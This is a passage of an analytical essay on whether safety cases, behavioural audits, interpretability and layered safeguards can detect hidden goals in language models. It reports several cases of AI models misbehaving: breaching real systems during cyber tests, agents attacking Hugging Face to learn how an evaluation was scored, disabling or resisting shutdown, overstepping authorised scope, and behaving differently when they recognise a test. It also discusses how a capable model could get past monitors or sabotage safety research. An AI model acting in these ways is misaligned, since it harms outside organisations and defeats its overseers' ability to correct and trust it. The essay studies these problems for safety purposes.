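If k is 500 and r is 100, a fifth of the data is enough. If r is 1,000, even the full dataset contains too few examples. Anthropic acknowledges that the real numbers might make the test impractical. The reasoning also assumes that a goal that arises naturally needs at least as many examples as a planted backdoor.

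Anthropic lists several other assumptions that may be false. A feature for harmful plans may also be active whenever the model writes about the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. The meaning of features may drift during a long task. Steering may produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong. Misalignment may also arise in ways that the model organisms don't resemble. Anthropic concluded that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

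Even if everything worked, it would only be highly likely that dangerous reasoning would be detected if it happened often enough to cause a bad outcome, so a dormant goal could still exist. Anthropic would have preferred to show directly that a model isn't malign, but knew of no promising way to do this in general. Another sketch therefore tries to rule out just one cause, in which later training strengthens malign characters that the model learned from its original training text.

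### Leaving the model's goals out of the main argument

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They split the probability that it leads to an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

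The middle factor is the closest to the question of hidden goals, but Balesni and colleagues don't rest their main argument on it because they think the science is too young. Their three core arguments are that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't cause serious harm by scheming even without safeguards, and that safeguards would stop it. They use evidence about the model's goals only as additional support. This could include tests that would catch a schemer before release, or reasons to think that training is unlikely to produce one.

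Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model can scheme and a 1% chance that a scheming model would get past the safeguards and cause an unacceptable outcome. Without evidence about whether a capable model would scheme, the cautious choice is to assume it would. Multiplying the three probabilities then gives a total risk of 0.8%. Good evidence that a capable model would scheme at most one time in ten would lower the total to at most 0.08%. Balesni and colleagues warn that anyone who put numbers on these factors today would very likely get them wrong, so the formula is mainly useful for separating the arguments about each factor.

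Arguments from inability become harder to make as models improve. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought that leading systems were close to being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires, though only in a form that people could oversee with a little effort. They also expected scheming to be much easier to detect in a model that can reason only in readable text. If a model can do the same reasoning in its activations, a developer has to rely more on safeguards or on the neglected middle factor.

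### What goes into an alignment assessment

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report of test results, with each major model. The company's broadest alignment test is an automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model investigates another. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, staff wrote about 1,150 scenarios, and the investigator runs 2,300 sessions for each model. The investigator can play the user, invent the results of software tools, write the opening of the model's answers, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A third model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions, including honesty and character.

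This large disposition map can show small changes in character. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic and less prone to hallucination than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" (excessively discouraging or moralising) answers. If a behaviour never appeared in 2,300 independent sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 0.13%. But each scenario was run twice, and if both runs always gave the same result, the bound would be about 0.26%. Either figure applies only to situations like those the staff thought of.

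By 2025, these assessments included interpretability. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers tracked how the model's internal representations changed during training, built probes to detect when it recognized a test, and measured what happened when they suppressed that recognition.

Internal readings can also help explain behaviour that testers have already seen. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. A transcript alone might not show whether a model misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it. Knowing which occurred helps developers decide what to fix, since better instructions might correct a misunderstanding but not a knowing violation. Internal readings are less useful for finding a goal that hasn't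 yet led to any suspicious action.

Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its testing of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had the best audit scores of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it had been given, but acknowledges that the testing still has limitations. Outside evaluators, including METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, also tested the model before release.

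*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, points out that the models that run and judge the tests come largely from the same family as the model under test. If they share a blind spot, they may all accept a bad answer, and adding more scenarios won't solve this. The critique also argues that reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It claims that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

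### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Researchers can measure how much a model's recognition of tests affects its behaviour by finding a direction in its activations that tracks this recognition, subtracting it and running the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, the earlier good results may have depended on its recognising the test.

Anthropic tried suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in honeypots (scenarios that offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave) and in longer auditing conversations. It did a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the system card passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

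If suppressing a model's recognition of tests causes only a modest rise in bad behaviour, that is fairly reassuring, provided the suppression worked. The model may still have recognised the tests through another representation, so the true effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because adding or subtracting any strong direction can disrupt a model and make it behave worse. Researchers can estimate this disruption by repeating the experiment with random directions. It is harder to prove that the model no longer recognises the tests at all, because researchers would have to rule out every representation it could use.

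Such experiments are increasingly needed. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to tell tests from real use, although this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. If a model can tell the two settings apart perfectly and they are equally likely beforehand, the information I in Santos-Grueiro's bound is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and the limit on how much behaviour can differ is √(2 × 0.69) ≈ 1.18. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends on how much behaviour it has seen change.

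In November 2026, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* criticised the evidence for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. For each audit transcript, an investigator with interpretability tools had examined the model's internal activity, and a judge had given a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A model that thinks nothing is at stake could be more careless rather than more careful.

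The missing information matters because the error in the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on which transcripts are affected by test recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, but never in the 43% where it responds to being tested. Its rate in the other 57% is then 1%/0.57, or about 1.75%. If the affected transcripts are otherwise like the rest, the measured rate is a bit more than half the true one, which is a tolerable error. But the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may also look the most contrived. If the model recognises nearly all of those as tests, the remaining transcripts contain few real temptations, and the true rate could be far higher than 1.75%. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the two groups of transcripts on similar scenarios.

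### From "very low" risk to "low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's full argument about misalignment in eight claims. The six that bear most directly on hidden goals are worded quite differently from one another.

| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low |
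| Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| Unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Expected harm is low |
| Safeguards against catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to work |
| Safeguards against catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to work |

The overall structure of Anthropic's case resembles the one Balesni and colleagues proposed, with separate arguments about ability, goals and safeguards. However, Anthropic relies much more on evidence about the model's goals than Balesni and colleagues thought the science could support in 2024.

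The third and fourth rows matter most here. Anthropic argues that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It argues that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm, which could be true even if such misalignment were fairly common. A goal that a model acts on only in rare circumstances belongs in the fourth row. One limitation listed in the report is that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

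Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" from four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, an examination of how it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. It judges that each argument alone shows pervasive misalignment to be "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from all four is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. If a model could defeat several of them just by recognising tests, together they would support the conclusion less than "very unlikely" suggests.

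Anthropic's summary risk assessments became less favorable during 2026. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as very low, and found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at low even though that model had the best audit scores to date, so a better map of the model's dispositions was evidently not enough to undo the effect of the incidents.

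In November Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 by explaining what had changed since the earlier argument. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model had stronger covert abilities, which weakened the support for the claims about both kinds of unknown misalignment. Anthropic kept its conclusions, saying the earlier evidence had been more than sufficient. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that this format encourages a company to dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. A developer could guard against this by stating in advance how much the evidence can weaken before the conclusion must change.

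### What testing caught and what it did not prevent

The disclosures concerned unauthorised actions. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. That same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

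These incidents don't prove that the models had long-standing hidden goals. A model told to attack simulated targets may mistake a real one for part of the exercise, and an agent that acts to raise its score may be pursuing the task too aggressively. According to a critic whom thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was best understood as misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they acted as they did. A working barrier would have prevented the harm without changing their tendency to act that way.

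Earlier testing had not prevented these actions, and that is what matters for release decisions. It would matter even if none of the models had hidden goals, because a safety case also has to cover harm from misunderstanding and excessive persistence. Developers have since begun to use the incidents as evidence. Anthropic added its scenarios based on real incidents, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in October OpenAI published tests of its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable the monitors. Such tests should make similar incidents less likely, but they can't include the first incident of a new kind.

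Ordinary testing can still stop a bad release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A problem like this is easy to find if it is common. A model that oversteps in 2% of tasks has only about a 0.2% chance of completing 300 independent tests without overstepping. The behaviour was reason enough to delay, so OpenAI didn't need to know whether a hidden goal was responsible.

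The same kind of evidence is a much weaker reason to release a model, because a model that passes every test might still fail on some other input. OpenAI's earlier decision on GPT-6 Astra didn't depend on ruling that out. Axios reported that the company had placed the model in its highest category of cyber risk and would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Restricting access can reduce misuse whatever the model's goals are, but it doesn't settle what the model might do on its own when people with access use it.

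### Testing the people who decide

A safety case is of little use if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. In their August 2026 proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is becoming more likely because companies are in a hurry and AI systems can now write coherent safety documents that no human has thought through. In the past, people who could produce a good safety case had usually learned enough about the system in the process.

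The method calls for two documents. The first sets out the understanding behind the decision. It has to show that the safety argument is logically sound, that its claims are based on facts, and that it either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. It also has to list the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. For example, a developer might assume that an audit resembles real use. That could be accurate enough for judging whether a model flatters people, but not for judging whether it hides its intentions from testers.

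The second document is a personal statement by the decision-maker, who claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they framed it that way. They must show that they can explain each one, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They must also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. For the audit, an examiner might ask what the decision-maker would expect to happen to the scores if researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and what result would change the decision.

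Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, and considered the risk that the agent might be scheming. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers don't currently make available. A second trial applied the method to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much greater.

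There is no evidence yet that the method can identify a decision-maker who understands too little. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for the personal statement, but nobody has taken them yet. The researchers also played the roles in the trials themselves, without the commercial pressure that makes the problem serious.

Hubinger's 2023 standard would require developers to explain what kind of model they had trained and why, but under Barrett and colleagues' method, an executive could do well by correctly explaining that nobody knows whether the model has a hidden goal. The executive would then have to defend releasing it anyway, perhaps for a limited use in which the safeguards don't depend on the answer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that recognizing an inability to understand a highly advanced system may itself be useful, and in some cases that inability would be a good reason not to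 deploy the system.

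## Layered defences that accept imperfect evidence

A developer who can't tell whether a model has a hidden goal can still make it hard for the model to act on one. Defence in depth means relying on several imperfect safeguards that should not all fail together, such as tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Neel Nanda recommended this approach in a 2025 post arguing that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He had done much to popularise interpretability, and he used to believe it was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable.

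### The hope for a brain scan

Nanda was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that testers can't rely on a model's behaviour when they are looking for deceit. He compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but it is obviously unreliable. He wants researchers to develop the equivalent of a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

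Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

He also warned developers to be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results. A scan is valuable because it is independent of training, like exam questions that students haven't seen. If developers train a model until its scan looks clean, the model may just learn to produce clean scans. Even consulting the scan too often while deciding how to train would gradually make it less reliable.

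Nanda originally meant to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After rereading Amodei's essay, he acknowledged that Amodei hadn't explicitly said this, apologised and changed his framing. Amodei says that interpretability isn't the only way to reduce risk, and his goal of detecting "most" problems falls well short of ruling out hidden goals. If a scan detected 90% of hidden goals, and a model had a 10% chance of having one beforehand, a clean scan would lower that chance to about 1.1%. They still disagree about whether interpretability is a realistic route to very high reliability.

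### Why Nanda expects no method to be reliable

A deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but faking its internal activity seems much harder. Nanda still sees an "isolated demand for rigor" in the conclusion that developers have to rely on interpretability, because people who draw it reject behavioural tests for being fallible without asking whether interpretability is fallible too.

Some of his reasons will be familiar from the attempts to list every feature. The tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answer to check their explanations against. He adds that models seem to combine some clean structure with a huge, messy collection of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that an ability as important as deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. These problems would remain even if no model tried to hide its thoughts. A clever model might also learn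 to arrange its computation so that the tools couldn't read it.

Nanda tentatively takes "high reliability" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will reach that level for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but he isn't very confident, since this is a forecast about future research.

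Nanda makes an exception for research done by AI systems, because he doesn't feel he can predict what many of them might discover. They could, for example, inspect every entry in a dictionary of features. At ten minutes per entry, one inspector would need about 650 years to get through the 34 million entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a thousand copies working in parallel about eight months. The dictionary would still be incomplete, and developers would have to trust the inspectors. He thinks that using such systems to oversee other AI should probably take priority.

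Nanda also thinks that researchers can make behavioural tests much better. They could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have already concluded that it isn't being tested. They could also ask many copies of a model the same questions and look for inconsistencies, since the copies can't coordinate their answers. One reader objected that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model's answers sound friendly than researchers put into a model organism's, so answers could become misleading sooner than internal activity does. Nanda agreed in principle, but had chosen methods he thought could work despite this.

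### From full understanding to useful tasks

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had reorganised its work around similar ideas. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reports that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision for the field probably dead. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges its methods by whether they solve practical tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism. Researchers are supposed to try the simplest methods first, even ones that don't involve looking inside the model.

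The team's main example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% with the suppression. Anthropic subtracted a direction that it had built using a single pair of contrasting prompts. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda points out that this simple method worked better than more complicated ones. The team acknowledges that the direction might itself contain something related to misalignment, which would make the 8% misleading, but doubts that it did.

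*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an investigation that needed no access to the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro learned partway through a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before it could finish, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction to follow. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told this, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

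In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes the aim of such investigations as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers try to find out why a model did one particular thing, not to prove that it would never do anything bad. The programme therefore doesn't try to show that a model has no hidden goal.

Some researchers think this gives up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares pragmatic methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again, without learning why the fix worked or when it will stop working. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point. He thinks a deeper understanding would be more likely to carry over to new kinds of AI, or at least to help developers see when a method is about to fail.

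Gao offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it trained new models designed to be easier to understand, so the comparison is less direct. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers have devised. He takes this to mean the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also shows how far researchers are from a complete explanation.

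A critic in the comments doubted that anyone could fully understand a model, even in principle. The critic argued that to answer a question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure made the answer wrong, which would require mastering more detail than one person can hold in their head. I think this is right for a claim like "the model has no hidden goal", though it doesn't rule out a machine-checked argument that no person could follow in full.

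*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises measuring progress by performance on tasks, and raises the concern that researchers will keep whatever beats simpler methods and drop work that increases understanding. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in this debate, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that people can build understandable AI at the frontier before superintelligent models are in wide use.

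### Three safeguards and a shared failure

How much protection several safeguards provide depends on how often they fail together. Suppose a developer has three, each of which misses 20% of hidden goals. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given goal is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause defeats all three. For each safeguard to miss 20% overall, its miss rate m in the other 90% of cases must satisfy

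0.1 + 0.9m = 0.2, and so m = 1/9.

If the safeguards fail independently in those other cases, the chance that all three miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or 10.1%, more than 12 times as high. A developer who tested the safeguards one at a time couldn't tell the two situations apart, because each safeguard misses 20% in both.

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before testing, and the safeguards raise no false alarms, a clean result from one safeguard lowers the chance to 2.2%. Clean results from three safeguards lower it to 0.09% if the safeguards are independent, but only to 1.1%, half the chance after one clean result, if they have the shared cause of failure.

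Adding more safeguards wouldn't help much, because the shared cause keeps the combined miss rate above 10%. Five independent safeguards would miss about 0.03% of hidden goals, which is better than Nanda's mark if we assume that every missed goal leads to a catastrophe and no detected one does. To show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer would have to test the safeguards on about 3,000 models with realistic hidden goals and detect the goal in every model.

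The calculation also assumes that any safeguard can raise the alarm by itself. Nanda suggests monitoring with a probe that checks everything and a more expensive test that runs only on what the probe flags. This reduces costs and false alarms, but the expensive test can't catch what the probe misses. If three safeguards in such a chain each miss 20% independently, the chain misses 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Developers can reduce this problem by making the probe more sensitive, or by also sending a random sample of unflagged answers to the expensive test.

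### Whether trait maps, probes and tests fail together

Trait maps, probes and behavioural tests all tend to miss a dormant goal, so a developer who used all three on the same inputs could get three clean results because none of those inputs activated the goal.

A model that recognises tests can also defeat more than one detection method. If it recognises a honeypot and decides to behave well, it may not lie, which leaves a deception probe with nothing to detect. But the Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests how one method can make up for another's weakness. Researchers used the model's internals to change the conditions of the behavioural test, which was more useful than applying a probe to the same well-behaved answers.

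One method can also inherit another's mistakes, as a fine-tuning monitor may if it learns to predict the results of a behavioural test.

But the methods don't always fail together. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, for example, sometimes picked up problems that the behavioural test missed. Researchers could measure the overlap by running all three methods on the same model organisms and counting how many escape all of them. With 56 independent models, as many as *AuditBench* has, we would expect about 0.4 to escape if the methods were independent and 5.7 if they had the shared cause described above. An experiment of that size could reveal a large shared weakness, but only for the kinds of goal researchers know how to plant.

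Safeguards that work in different ways are more likely to fail for different reasons. A monitor that runs after release may catch a goal that was dormant during testing, and a limit on the model's access to servers doesn't depend on detecting the goal. One reader of Nanda's post noted that research on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned, mostly relies on showing that a model can't do certain things.

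Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote *Scheming AIs*, has argued for a behavioural science of AI alongside tools for seeing inside models. Such a science would look for general rules about how training shapes behaviour, so that developers could predict what a model will do in situations they can't safely test. One early finding of this kind is that training on insecure code can change a model's whole character. General rules could give a developer a reason beyond one model's test results to think that it will behave well elsewhere, which Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows to be necessary. But the rules would also have to hold when a model has a real opportunity to do serious harm, and experimenters can't safely create that situation to check.

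### Evidence that convinces other people

Detecting a hidden goal is useful only if somebody acts on the finding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that evidence of misalignment will probably need to be at least partly behavioural to persuade people to take strong action, such as withdrawing a model.

Greenblatt imagines a method that makes a model report honestly what it expects to happen. It produces a warning that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. He doubts that the warning would lead to a strong response, however good the evidence for the method. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that becomes suspiciously active when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape. He thinks internal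 evidence could still help show whether a model that had sabotaged research did so on purpose.

Amodei expects almost the opposite, since he considers interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. One commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested reconciling the two views by using an understanding of the model to produce the bad behaviour. For example, researchers who studied the features of an image classifier worked out that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the classifier answer "shark". Anyone could then see the mistake without understanding the features. Similarly, a probe's alarm could lead researchers to a prompt on which a model openly misbehaves. This is a good answer if they can find such a prompt, but there may be none if the model is waiting for an opportunity that testers can't imitate.

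Another commenter pointed out that doctors sometimes treat patients who have an abnormal brain recording but no outward symptoms, because experience has shown which patterns predict illness. A probe with a similar track record might persuade people too. To build that record, however, researchers would need many models whose misalignment they had confirmed in some other way. The commenter also admitted that decision-makers reluctant to act could dismiss internal evidence more easily than a visible misdeed.

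Greenblatt's view fits Anthropic's risk estimates in 2026, which rose after real incidents and didn't fall when a later model did well in audits. Even so, internal evidence can help a developer who wants to know the truth, whether or not it would convince a regulator.

Safeguards could also fail together if managers were reluctant to act on alarms, because the same few people usually decide how to respond to all of them. Three independent safeguards that each miss 20% of hidden goals would together catch 99.2%. If managers acted on only half of those findings, they would stop fewer than half of the hidden goals.

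### A more capable adversary

The calculations so far use average miss rates, but a capable model may be able to choose when to misbehave. Suppose all the safeguards fail together in only one situation in a million. They would almost always catch a model that misbehaved at random, but a model that could recognise those rare situations might misbehave only in them, and the safeguards would miss it every time.

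One more hopeful reader of Nanda's post said he could beat the chess program Stockfish if it started without its queen, and suggested that safeguards might give people a similar advantage over a superintelligence. Nanda replied that Stockfish wasn't trained for such games, whereas a superintelligence would know about the safeguards and could reason about how to get round them. Other readers mentioned a version of Leela trained to play without its queen. It reportedly plays at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limits, which is high enough to beat most people. Leela would still lose with a large enough handicap, but nobody knows how much safeguards would handicap a superintelligence, which might also find ways to change the rules.

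Nanda doesn't claim that layers would be enough against such a system. He thinks people will have to avoid building superintelligence, risk releasing it without fully reliable safeguards, or get earlier AI systems to find better methods. He values layers mainly for these earlier systems, which could be dangerous but should be much easier to test and control. A safeguard that a superintelligence could defeat can still help with them, because each extra obstacle makes deception harder and riskier.

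I find this persuasive as a reason to use layers now. But if developers rely on earlier systems to find better methods, the layers have to protect that research from sabotage. To mislead its developers, a model with a hidden goal might need to insert errors into many projects, giving them many chances to notice. Those chances wouldn't help if the errors were too subtle for reviewers to recognise, and developers might then trust a new safety method based on the model's report that it worked.
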